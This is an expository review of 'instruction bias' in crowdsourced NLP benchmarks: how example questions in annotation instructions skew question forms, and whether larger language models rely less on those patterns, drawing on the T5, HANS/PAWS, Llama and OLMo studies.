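# Benchmark overestimation from annotation-instruction patterns: the effects of model size and pattern frequency

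## How example questions in annotation instructions shape a benchmark

In language model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score on it is used as a measure of a wider ability such as reading comprehension or common sense. Many benchmarks are crowdsourced. Researchers post a writing task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and paid workers (called annotators or crowdworkers) write the questions. The workers follow annotation instructions, which describe the task and give sample items. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022 preprint, published at EACL 2023), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues argued that workers copy the wording of the samples, so a few question forms dominate the finished dataset. They used the term "instruction bias" for the over-representation in a dataset of wording from its annotation instructions.

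Researchers usually split one collection of questions into a training set and a test set, so a question form that is common in one tends to be common in the other. A model trained on that form may then get a test score that overstates how well it would handle the same task worded differently. Parmar and colleagues linked this effect to model size and to how often the form appears in training, but both claims are open to dispute.

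### From sample items to collected questions

MC-TACO, a set of 1,893 questions about the timing of events, was built in a fairly typical way. In *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a sentence from an older reading dataset and asked for a question on one of five topics, such as how long an event lasts or how often it happens. The sentence could not contain the answer. Two more workers then checked the question for grammar, logic and fit with the rules, and it stayed in only if both approved. Software generated more candidate answers, for instance by changing "1 day" to "10 days". Four workers marked each candidate as likely or unlikely, and only candidates on which all four agreed were kept.

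These checks catch questions that are wrong, ungrammatical or too easy, but not questions that are too similar to one another. One sample item for MC-TACO was "how long did Jack play basketball?" A worker who substitutes another name and verb has written a valid question, which will pass every later stage.

Workers also have a reason to reuse the wording of example questions, since it saves time. Quoref (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of coreference resolution, the skill of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Its workers earned seven dollars for a batch of ten questions and typically spent twenty minutes on a batch, or two minutes a question including reading. The instructions gave them a ready-made opening. Two of the five good sample questions printed in the paper begin "What is the name of the".

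Newer benchmarks draw on a wider range of sources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found new handcrafted items in 43.3% of them, items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% and items generated by a language model in 31.2%, with many benchmarks mixing sources. Reused items keep their old question forms. Generated items may copy patterns from the examples in a prompt, as *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) documents for synthetic tables.

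### Extracting the dominant pattern

To define what counts as copying, Parmar and colleagues looked in the instructions of each of 14 benchmarks for a dominant pattern, the word pattern that recurred most often among the sample items. The duration part of MC-TACO had three samples: the one about Jack, "how long did he do his homework?" and "how long did it take for him to get the Visa?"

They first read the samples and noted any run of two or more words that recurred. Here all three contain "how long did". They then merged runs that have similar meanings or share most of their words, so "how long did", "how long was" and "how long does" became "How long AUX", where AUX stands for any of twenty auxiliary verbs. They chose the most frequent merged pattern, which here covers all three samples, as the dominant one. Finally, they used a plain string search to count the dataset items that contain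 this pattern. Those items are called pattern examples, and the rest are non-pattern examples. The pattern share of a training or test set is the fraction of its items that are pattern examples.

Much of this rests on judgement, especially the merging. "What is the name" is a specific phrase, while "What AUX" matches any question that opens with "What is", "What did" or "What would", and is the dominant pattern for four whole datasets and part of MC-TACO. Parmar and colleagues consider their counts underestimates because they tracked one pattern per dataset and missed most paraphrases. That is fair for narrow phrases, but the counts for broad patterns can be too high because the search also picks up questions that would have taken that form under any instructions.

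### How common the patterns are

The table gives Parmar and colleagues' results for all 14 datasets. They split MC-TACO into five subsets by topic, and the table includes only the duration subset.

| Dataset | What it tests | Dominant pattern | Share of instruction examples (%) | Share of training set (%) | Share of test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | Clarifying a search request | Are / Would / Do you | 72.2 | 85.1 | 89.0 |
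| CosmosQA | Commonsense reading | What AUX | 87.5 | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| DROP | Numerical reasoning over text | How many field goals / yards / points / touchdowns | 70.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DuoRC | Reading of paraphrased text | How old / How / What / Who AUX | 70.0 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step questions | (In / Of / From) Which / What AUX | 87.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| HybridQA | Tables combined with text | Which AUX | 29.4 | 25.7 | 15.1 |
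| MC-TACO (duration) | How long events last | How long AUX | 100 | none | 87.6 |
| MultiRC | Reading across sentences | What AUX | 14.3 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | How do / can | 66.7 | 43.7 | 42.9 |
| QASC | Combining facts | What AUX | 57.1 | 49.3 | 47.0 |
| Quoref | Coreference | What is the (full / real / first / last) name | 36.4 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| ROPES | Applying a text to a new situation | Which AUX | 42.9 | 74.1 | 20.7 |
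| SciQA | Science questions | What AUX | 100 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving an ambiguous reference | because / so / while / since / but the | 73.7 | 63.4 | 63.1 |

When the five MC-TACO subsets are counted separately, the dominant pattern covers on average 72.7% of instruction examples (the preprint reports 71.8%, but its own rows average 72.7%), and 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items that workers wrote. MC-TACO raises these averages because it is counted five times, each time with the pattern in 100% of its instruction examples. Counting every dataset once lowers the average to about 65% for instruction examples and about 56% for test items. The finding still holds, since one pattern covers more than half of the sample items in 10 of the 14 datasets.

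It is harder to tell from the table whether the workers got the pattern from the samples. In MultiRC, "What AUX" occurs in only one of seven sample items, so no pattern recurs in the instructions, yet "What AUX" appears in 38.4% of the training questions. Workers may have used it without copying, since English speakers ask many questions that begin with "What is". The DuoRC pattern covers nearly every question that opens with "how", "what" or "who", so a share of 85% is not surprising. Across the 13 datasets with a training figure, the share in the instructions and the share in the training set correlate at about 0.5. A positive correlation is expected if workers copy, but with 13 points this one is not statistically significant.

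Narrow patterns are better evidence, and the clearest one is in Quoref. "What is the name" and its variants appear in 36.4% of the instruction examples (4 of 11), and workers used them even more often, in 57% of the training items. In HybridQA, whose questions require both a table and the text linked to it, the pattern was less common in the data than in the instructions, falling from 29.4% of instruction examples (5 of 17) to 25.7% of training items and 15.1% of test items.

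The two projects differed in several respects at once. For *HybridQA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2020) showed workers abundant examples with detailed explanations, illustrated several kinds of reasoning step, and had five graduate students accept or reject each batch of six questions. The team also highlighted regions of the table, because workers favoured the top rows, and rejected batches whose answers all came from the opening sentences of a passage. These measures did not directly target the wording of questions, though they probably made it harder to keep writing the same one. The drop from training to test may reflect the mix of questions, since the test set was half simple and half hard, while simple questions made up 65% of the whole dataset.

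Besides its sample questions, Quoref had other features that favoured "What is the name". Only 21 workers wrote the final set of more than 24,000 questions, an average of well over a thousand each, so a few personal habits could affect much of the dataset. About 40% of the paragraphs summarise film plots, which are full of named characters. Workers could submit a question only if a language model running in the background got it wrong, which rewarded any phrasing that happened to make the model fail. The instructions also listed "Whose memoir was called Dreams from My Father?" as a bad question because "Obama" and "Barack Obama" both answer it, and a worker could reasonably conclude that asking for a name outright was safer.

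Including many examples in the instructions does not solve the problem either. Parmar and colleagues report that the pattern was more frequent in the data than in the instructions for five datasets (ClariQ, DuoRC, MultiRC, Quoref and ROPES), all of which had relatively many instruction examples. For ROPES, this is true only of the training set, where the pattern's frequency was 74.1%, compared with 20.7% in the test set.

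### Do the sample items cause the copying?

An experiment is needed to tell whether annotators copy the examples or would naturally phrase questions that way, and Parmar and colleagues ran a small one. They asked graduate students in natural language processing to write five questions on event duration, following the MC-TACO instructions, and five on coreference, following the Quoref instructions, and ten people responded. One version of the instructions included examples and the other did not. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without, and 32% of the coreference questions used "What is the name", compared with 8% without. The students also used fewer distinct patterns when they saw examples, 4 instead of 10 for duration and 5 instead of 9 for coreference.

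Ten writers provide only weak evidence. The percentages fit fifty questions per condition, which makes the comparison 34 against 19 for duration and 16 against 4 for coreference. If all fifty questions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11 to 49 points for the 30-point difference in duration and about 9 to 39 points for the 24-point difference in coreference. They are not independent, because each person wrote five, and someone who opens one question with "how long" is likely to open the next the same way. If the correlation among one person's questions is 0.5, fifty questions carry about as much information as seventeen independent ones, and both intervals include zero. A paired comparison would be more precise if the same ten people wrote under both conditions, but Parmar and colleagues do not state whether they did, or in what order. The writers were also students of the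 field, and they had no per-question pay to encourage rushing.

The condition without samples provides the only available estimate of how people phrase these questions unprompted. Zhou and colleagues define duration as "how long an event takes", so the words "how long" are almost built into the task, and 38% of the students' questions used them without samples. Coreference doesn't call for "What is the name" in the same way. Only 8% of the students' questions used that phrase without samples, so Quoref's 57% seems far above the natural rate. With samples, the students reached 32%, which suggests that imitation may not account for all of Quoref's figure.

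A larger experiment on a neighbouring task also found that examples can narrow what people write, and perhaps widen it too. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) had crowdworkers reword sentences, collecting 200 paraphrases under each of 13 conditions. They measured diversity with PINC, a score that rises as a paraphrase shares fewer word sequences with its original. Paraphrases scored 63 when workers saw no examples, 55 when they saw two examples that only swapped words, and 68 when the examples changed both the words and the sentence structure, although the difference between 63 and 68 was not statistically significant.

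Jiang and colleagues also found that only 74% of paraphrases kept the original meaning when workers saw the richer examples, compared with 90% when they saw the word-swapping ones. Dataset creators who want to reject few responses therefore have a reason to choose plain, uniform examples. However, paraphrasing is a different task from writing questions, and PINC compares each paraphrase with its source, whereas instruction bias concerns how similar workers' questions are to one another.

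### Measuring the gap

Over-represented wording inflates a benchmark score only if models do better on it. To test whether they do, Parmar and colleagues took models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on one dataset at a time. They then scored each model separately on the test examples that followed the pattern and those that did not. For Quoref, these groups contained 1,451 and 967 questions.

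The score is F1, which gives partial credit for word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Precision is the fraction of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the fraction of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "Emperor Basil I" and the model returns "Basil I", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Papers usually report the average over questions, multiplied by 100.

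The gap is the score on pattern test examples minus the score on non-pattern test examples, in points. The relative gap divides the gap by the score on pattern examples, and this is the percentage that Parmar and colleagues report. For the smaller of their two main models on Quoref, in the 2022 preprint:

gap = 85.8 − 71.7 = 14.1 points; relative gap = 14.1 / 85.8 = 16.4%.

The choice between the two measures can change how large the gap looks. On ClariQ, the same model scored 30.7 and 25.9, a gap of only 4.8 points, but because the scores are low, the relative gap is 15.6%, nearly the same as on Quoref.

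"Size" here means the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Parmar and colleagues mainly compare two versions of Google's T5 language model, T5-base (220 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million). For DROP, they used a specialised arithmetic model with 355 million parameters and tested no larger version, so the DROP results cannot be used to compare sizes.

### Question forms and spurious correlations

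Research on instruction bias grew out of earlier work on the patterns crowdworkers leave in their data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied SNLI, a dataset in which workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. A simple classifier given only the worker's sentence picked the right label 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were signs of a false sentence. Gururangan and colleagues already suspected that the instructions contributed to such patterns. The instructions included an example that paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors", and generic words like "animal" and "outdoors" became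 typical of the true sentences across the dataset.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied bias from individual question writers. One worker wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and a model's accuracy on it rose from 52.2% to 56.4% when the model also received the identity of each question's writer. On questions by workers who were absent from the training data, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. They advised using different writers for training and test questions. This separation cannot remove instruction bias, because both groups read the same instructions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) had already linked such bias to instructions, remarking in a footnote to *Competency Problems* that common patterns in DROP and ROPES derive from what annotators were told.

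The SNLI findings concern spurious correlations, which are links between a surface feature and the right answer that hold in the training data but not in general. For example, "nobody" in an SNLI sentence is associated with the label "false", and a model can use this link without reading the original sentence. The pattern "What is the name" in Quoref questions is different because it is frequent but not spurious. A model can legitimately infer from it that the answer is a name, but not whose name it is.

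If x is the presence of a feature and y is the answer, pattern share is P(x), how often the feature occurs, while a spurious correlation depends on P(y | x), how the answers are distributed when the feature is present. Gardner and colleagues model how a spurious correlation arises using a writer who starts out unbiased but discards, with probability r, any example that pairs the feature with the "wrong" one of two labels. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the favoured label then has probability 1/(2 − r), which is 1/2 when r is 0, 2/3 when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1. A worker who repeatedly writes "What is the name" questions, each about a different character, raises P(x) but leaves r at 0.

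Sample items can produce either effect. The SNLI samples paired each label with particular wording, so annotators who copied that wording made it a clue to the label. The Quoref samples gave annotators a pattern for wording questions but did not tie it to particular answers.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found researchers using "spurious correlation" in three senses: a link with no apparent reason behind it, a link that fails to generalise (the sense adopted here), and any link between a single word and a label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argued that almost every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so identifying the harmful cases requires knowledge of the subject. A question form can also play a part in a shortcut. When Dasigi and colleagues examined a model's correct answers on Quoref, 51%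 were the first or the most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph, compared with 12% for the questions it got wrong. A model might learn to answer "What is the name" questions with the most prominent name in the paragraph, but showing this would take evidence from the dataset in question beyond a high pattern share.

Spurious correlations and instruction patterns also differ in their remedies. A counterexample is a training example in which a spurious correlation fails, such as an SNLI sentence that contains "nobody" and is true. It penalises a model for relying on the word. A non-pattern example, such as a Quoref question that begins with "Where", gives the model practice with another form of question but doesn't contradict any correlation. Results on how models of different sizes treat spurious correlations, or how many counterexamples they need, therefore apply to instruction patterns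 only by analogy.

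## The case that larger models are less affected

A language model learns from ordinary text during pretraining, a much longer stage than the fine-tuning on a benchmark that follows. If pretraining has taught the model to track which person each name or pronoun in a paragraph refers to, it only needs the Quoref questions to learn what the task looks like. It should then answer "Where" questions nearly as well as "What is the name" questions. A model that has to learn the skill from Quoref itself gets most of its practice on one question form and may do poorly on the others.

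Larger models usually learn more from pretraining. If performance depends on that learning, the gap between pattern and non-pattern questions should shrink as models grow, and a benchmark with repetitive questions should overestimate small models more than large ones. Parmar and colleagues reported that the gap shrank with model size.

### The T5 comparison

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so Parmar and colleagues used only seven of their 14 datasets. On six of them they fine-tuned T5 and BART, a comparable model from Facebook, each in a base and a large size. On DROP they used only the specialised arithmetic model, NumNet+. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, and averaged the F1 scores.

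They trained the models either on the full training set or on only its pattern examples, which for Quoref were 11,052 of 19,399 questions. They tested both versions on the same questions, which included non-pattern examples.

The scores below come from the later version of the paper, and some differ slightly from the preprint figures given earlier. Each cell lists the figure for T5-base first and T5-large second, except for DROP, which has a single figure, for NumNet+. A negative relative gap means the model did better on the non-pattern examples.

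Trained on pattern examples only:

| Dataset | Score on pattern examples | Score on non-pattern examples | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 / 30.3 | 27.4 / 26.3 | 10.2 / 13.2 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 75.7 | 31.8 | 58.0 |
| MultiRC | 40.5 / 42.0 | 33.7 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 11.0 |
| PIQA | 20.7 / 21.8 | 15.0 / 15.3 | 27.5 / 29.8 |
| Quoref | 85.9 / 92.1 | 66.0 / 81.1 | 23.2 / 11.9 |
| ROPES | 57.0 / 57.8 | 42.0 / 58.2 | 26.3 / −0.7 |
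| SciQA | 80.7 / 82.8 | 79.7 / 81.9 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Average | 55.9 / 54.5 | 42.2 / 50.0 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

Trained on the full training set:

| Dataset | Score on pattern examples | Score on non-pattern examples | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 / 30.7 | 26.9 / 26.9 | 11.8 / 12.4 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 76.0 | 78.9 | −3.8 |
| MultiRC | 40.5 / 42.4 | 39.0 / 44.5 | 3.7 / −5.0 |
| PIQA | 20.7 / 21.9 | 19.8 / 20.6 | 4.4 / 5.9 |
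| Quoref | 86.7 / 92.1 | 73.1 / 81.1 | 15.7 / 11.9 |
| ROPES | 59.9 / 59.0 | 48.7 / 64.2 | 18.7 / −8.8 |
| SciQA | 80.6 / 82.8 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 0.5 / −0.1 |
| Average | 56.4 / 54.8 | 52.4 / 53.4 | 7.1 / 2.6 |

The average relative gap falls from 24.5% for the base models to 8.3% for the large ones with pattern-only training, and from 7.1% to 2.6% with full training. The base averages include DROP and the large ones can't, but the gap still falls without it, since the base averages for the six shared datasets are about 16% and 10%.

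The best evidence for this view is that, on three datasets, the larger model's advantage was greatest on questions with wording that neither model had seen in fine-tuning. With pattern-only training on Quoref, T5-large beat T5-base by 6.2 points on pattern questions and by 15.1 points on the rest. The gains were 0.8 and 16.2 points on ROPES, and 1.5 and 3.7 on MultiRC. A model that was simply better at everything would have gained similar amounts on both kinds of question.

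SciQA adds little evidence, because even T5-base showed almost no gap on it. On ClariQ and PIQA, however, the relative gap is larger for T5-large than for T5-base in both training conditions. The increases are small (11.8% to 12.4% and 4.4% to 5.9% with full training) and could be noise, since Parmar and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds. T5-large was also hardly better than T5-base at these two tasks. With full training, none of its four scores on them was more than 1.2 points higher. This may matter, because if skill closes the gap, a larger model with no more skill at a task shouldn't have a smaller gap on it.

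ROPES is a bigger problem for the averages. It accounts for over 60% of the decline across the six shared datasets with pattern-only training and over 70% with full training. Yet its test set has only 42 pattern questions, so each one is worth more than two points of the pattern score. With full training, its gap also reversed, from 11.2 points in favour of pattern questions to 5.2 points against them, which offsets positive gaps from other datasets in the average.

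Quoref provides stronger evidence, with 2,418 test questions and a gap that narrows with model size under both conditions. However, its T5-large scores are 92.1 and 81.1 in both tables, and no other row repeats both scores exactly. Adding 8,347 non-pattern questions to the training set raised T5-base from 66.0 to 73.1 on non-pattern questions but apparently did nothing for T5-large. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the error is in the pattern-only table, the true gap there is probably wider than 11.9%, and the gap shrinks less with size than it appears to.

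Parmar and colleagues describe the BART results as similar, but BART's average relative gap fell only from 27.9% to 22.2% with pattern-only training and stayed at about 10.5% with full training.

### The pretraining explanation

Parmar and colleagues suggest that large models may be less sensitive because they have more capacity to pick up knowledge and skills in pretraining, but their experiment doesn't test this. They fine-tuned models that were already pretrained, so they never varied the amount or kind of pretraining independently of size. They also didn't measure how well each model answered the non-pattern questions before fine-tuning, which would have shown whether T5-large was already better at them.

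Pattern-only training rules out one explanation for larger models doing better on non-pattern questions. When trained on the full set, a larger model might do better just because it learns more from the minority of non-pattern questions, but the pattern-only set contains none. T5-large still scored 81.1 out of 100 on differently worded Quoref questions after training only on "What is the name" questions. That ability came either from pretraining, as Parmar and colleagues suggest, or from generalising further from the same training questions. The second explanation would also favour larger models, but because of how they learn in fine-tuning, without requiring them to know more at the start.

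One way to tell these apart is to hold a model's size fixed and change its pretraining, as an older experiment did for a different kind of pattern.

### Parameters and pretraining text: HANS and PAWS

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million, and both were pretrained on 16 GB of text. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large were pretrained on about 160 GB. The comparison also included a BERT-base model with no pretraining.

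The first task used MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs of sentences made in the same way as SNLI's but from a wider range of sources. A model classifies whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence usually follows from the first when it reuses its words, so a model can get many MNLI items right by checking for shared words.

HANS is a test set in which that shortcut fails. Its 30,000 sentence pairs come from templates, and the second sentence always repeats words from the first. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" takes all its words from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", but doesn't follow from it. A model that relies on overlap predicts that the second sentence follows from the first in every pair, and scores about 50%.

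PAWS applies the same idea to paraphrases. The training data was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of 364,000 question pairs, some of which are paraphrases. QQP pairs made of the same words nearly always have the same meaning. The 677 PAWS pairs include many that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

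Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times on the ordinary training data and reported average accuracy, with standard deviations (shown in brackets for the two challenge sets):

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 (0.2) | 83.0 | 40.6 (1.9) |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 (3.4) | 90.8 | 36.1 (0.8) |
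| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 (0.6) | 91.3 | 40.1 (1.8) |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 (0.9) | 91.5 | 42.6 (1.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 (1.6) | 89.0 | 39.5 (4.8) |

Within each family, the larger model scores higher on HANS, and by more than one would expect from its general improvement. Going from base to large added 1.7 points on MNLI for both BERT and RoBERTa, but on HANS it added 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa.

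Pretraining on more text helped even more. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa added 11.6 points on HANS at base size and 5.7 at large size. RoBERTa-base also beat BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. Size accounts for somewhere between 3.0 and 8.9 of the 14.6 points that RoBERTa-large gains over BERT-base, so crediting the whole gain to size would overstate its effect. This split is approximate, because RoBERTa's training differed from BERT's in other ways besides the amount of text.

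These results support half of the explanation that Parmar and colleagues offered. Pretraining matters, since BERT-base scored no better than chance on HANS without it. But a smaller model pretrained on more text can outperform a larger one, so parameter count is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned before fine-tuning.

The length of fine-tuning also matters. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, rather than the typical three or four. BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in earlier work, so the longer training may have improved accuracy about as much as tripling the model's size. Every model in the table had the same number of passes, so the size comparison is fair, but comparisons across papers may not be.

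The PAWS results support this view much less. BERT-large beat BERT-base by 4.0 points, while RoBERTa-large did 3.1 points worse than RoBERTa-base, though its standard deviation was too large for the drop to be informative. None of the pretrained models reached 43%, and BERT-base did worse than the same model without pretraining. Tu and colleagues think that models need more training examples for PAWS because its sentences are longer and differ in subtler ways. Even the gains on HANS depended on a small number of counterexamples in MNLI, and most of the pretrained models fell to near chance when the researchers removed enough of them.

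HANS tests a spurious correlation, so its figures can't be used to estimate how large the gap on Quoref should be. They are useful here mainly for showing that model size and pretraining text are separate causes that researchers can easily confuse.

### Newer models of one family

Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which removes most of that confusion. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested all three on HANS, MNLI and three other inference datasets, putting a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Accuracy rose with size on every dataset except one, where it levelled off at 70 billion parameters. On a subset of MNLI for which 100 people had labelled each item, the three models scored 49.5%, 57.7% and 64.0% against the original labels.

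Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smaller model never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, while the larger one soon scored higher on most of the datasets. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained for longer, did much better, so Madaan and colleagues conclude that models of this size acquire the skill late in pretraining. A small model can therefore partly close the gap by training on more text, much as RoBERTa-base did.

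This is good evidence that larger models learn more inference skill from the same text, but it doesn't settle whether that skill makes them less dependent on familiar wording. The 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch failed on ordinary MNLI items as well as on HANS, so its problem was a general inability to do the task, not the word-overlap shortcut in particular.

Studies that change only a superficial feature of the input address the question more directly. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, a model may favour answers in certain positions. Of the recent studies, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most favourable to larger models. It reports that the score of Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, fluctuated strongly as the correct answer moved between positions, while the score of the 32-billion-parameter version fluctuated much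 less. However, a bias towards option A has little to do with how someone phrased the question.

Robustness doesn't always keep improving as models get larger. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tests models that answer using retrieved documents, and varies features of those documents that shouldn't affect the answer, such as their format. In the Qwen2.5 family, robustness generally improved from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, but at 72 billion it fell significantly for three of the five types of feature.

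In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small edits to the wording of test items, such as misspelling a word, turning an active sentence into a passive one or adding a negation, and counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They conclude that scaling helps only with surface-level edits. This is partial support at best, because asking a question in a different form usually changes its syntax, and the models they tested did worse on natural changes of syntax or style than on flipped letters.

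A recent result shows no real size effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from MNLI items and tested two OLMo 3 models trained on the same data. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 68% of its above-chance performance and the 32-billion-parameter model kept 70%, which suggests that both could use cues other than the content.

All of these recent studies tested models by prompting them. Two other studies are closer to instruction bias because they examine what models learn from fine-tuning data.

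Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted flaws in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Some flaws were spurious correlations, such as a date that appeared only in correct answers. Others made the data narrow, for example by using maths problems whose answers all fell between 1 and 5. This second kind is closer to a dominant question form, although it narrows the answers and not the wording. After evaluating 162 fine-tuned models, Shuieh and colleagues wrote that larger models may be more robust overall but called the evidence inconclusive. The smaller models did slightly better on some of the instruction-following tasks.

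The closest modern counterpart to the T5 comparison comes from Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched those examples for incidental patterns. In one pattern, prompts with the phrase "Write a Python function" were followed by bare code, with no opening remark such as "Sure, here is the code". They then added the phrase to other prompts and measured how much more often a model left out the remark. They tested two more patterns the same way, including one that linked questions in Malay or Indonesian to short answers.

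The 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently overfit to the three patterns, which is consistent with the view that larger models are less affected. But the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models had also learned the patterns to a significant degree, and Murray and colleagues saw no clear trend with size.

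## The case that size does not remove reliance on patterns

T5-large had a smaller gap on Quoref than T5-base, but it still scored 11 points lower on non-pattern questions than on "What is the name" questions. Fine-tuning adjusts a model until it predicts its training examples well, and recurring phrasing can help a large model do this as much as a small one. Pretraining may give the large model another way to find the answer, but nothing in fine-tuning stops it from using the phrasing too. If that is right, models of every size should rely on patterns, even if larger ones rely on them less.

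Two studies compare several sizes of one model family after fine-tuning on identical data. In one, researchers planted the patterns, while in the other they searched for patterns in data that developers had assembled for ordinary use.

### One sentence form for each subject area

If a model answers "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?", it may have used the meaning of the question, or it may only have learned that sentences of this form ask for a country. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested for the second possibility. They define a sentence's form as its sequence of parts of speech (adverb, verb, name and so on). When they kept the sequence but filled it with nonsense, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a model still answered "France". Such a model could wrongly answer a question about Parisian food if the question has the form it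 associates with geography.

A model might also answer "France" because it has memorised Paris and France as a pair. It would then give that answer whatever the form of the sentence, so a useful test would keep the pair but use a form that belongs to another subject.

Shaib and colleagues built 21,606 training items from facts in Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own sentence form. Facts about countries, for example, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording was deliberately vague so that no word such as "located" would reveal the subject area.

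They then fine-tuned base and instruct versions of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The base models have only had pretraining, while the instruct models have also been trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model completed a sentence correctly, first in the sentence form of the fact's own area and then in another area's form. The paraphrases reword each sentence and change its grammar.

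| Model | Trained sentence: own area | Trained sentence: other area | Drop | Paraphrase: own area | Paraphrase: other area | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 1B | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Instruct, 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Instruct, 13B | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Base, 1B | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Base, 7B | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
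| Base, 13B | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

On the sentences used in training, accuracy falls by about half at every model size when a fact is moved into the sentence form of another subject area. For both base and instruct models, the drop is smallest at 7 billion parameters and no smaller at 13 billion than at 1 billion. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training reduces the reliance on form.

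The paraphrase results are more mixed. Larger models do much better on paraphrases in the fact's own area, but their accuracy also drops more when the paraphrase comes from another area. This is partly because the smallest models got only about half of the own-area paraphrases right, so their accuracy had less room to fall. That doesn't explain everything, since the 13-billion-parameter instruct model scored 0.50 on other-area paraphrases, below the 7-billion-parameter model's 0.63.

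The same table also contains evidence for the opposite view. The nearest equivalent to the gap between pattern and non-pattern questions is a model's score on the trained sentence minus its score on the paraphrase, both in the fact's own area. For the instruct models, this difference falls from 0.40 at 1 billion parameters to 0.17 at 7 billion and 0.10 at 13 billion. For the base models, it falls from 0.44 to 0.32 and then 0.13. By this measure, larger models rely much less on patterns. However, size does not weaken the link between a sentence form and a subject area, which is a spurious correlation and not just a frequent pattern.

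Even that link is open to another interpretation, because the sentences are vague. A sentence that associates Catalonia with something unspecified doesn't indicate which fact about Catalonia to give. During training, the sentence form supplied this information, so it made sense for the models to use it. In one printed example, the expected answer for Catalonia was "Spain", but the sentence had the form used for stating what kind of thing something is, and the 7-billion model answered "province". That counts as an error, although it is a reasonable completion. A larger model has no better basis for choosing "Spain", so it isn't surprising that size made little difference.

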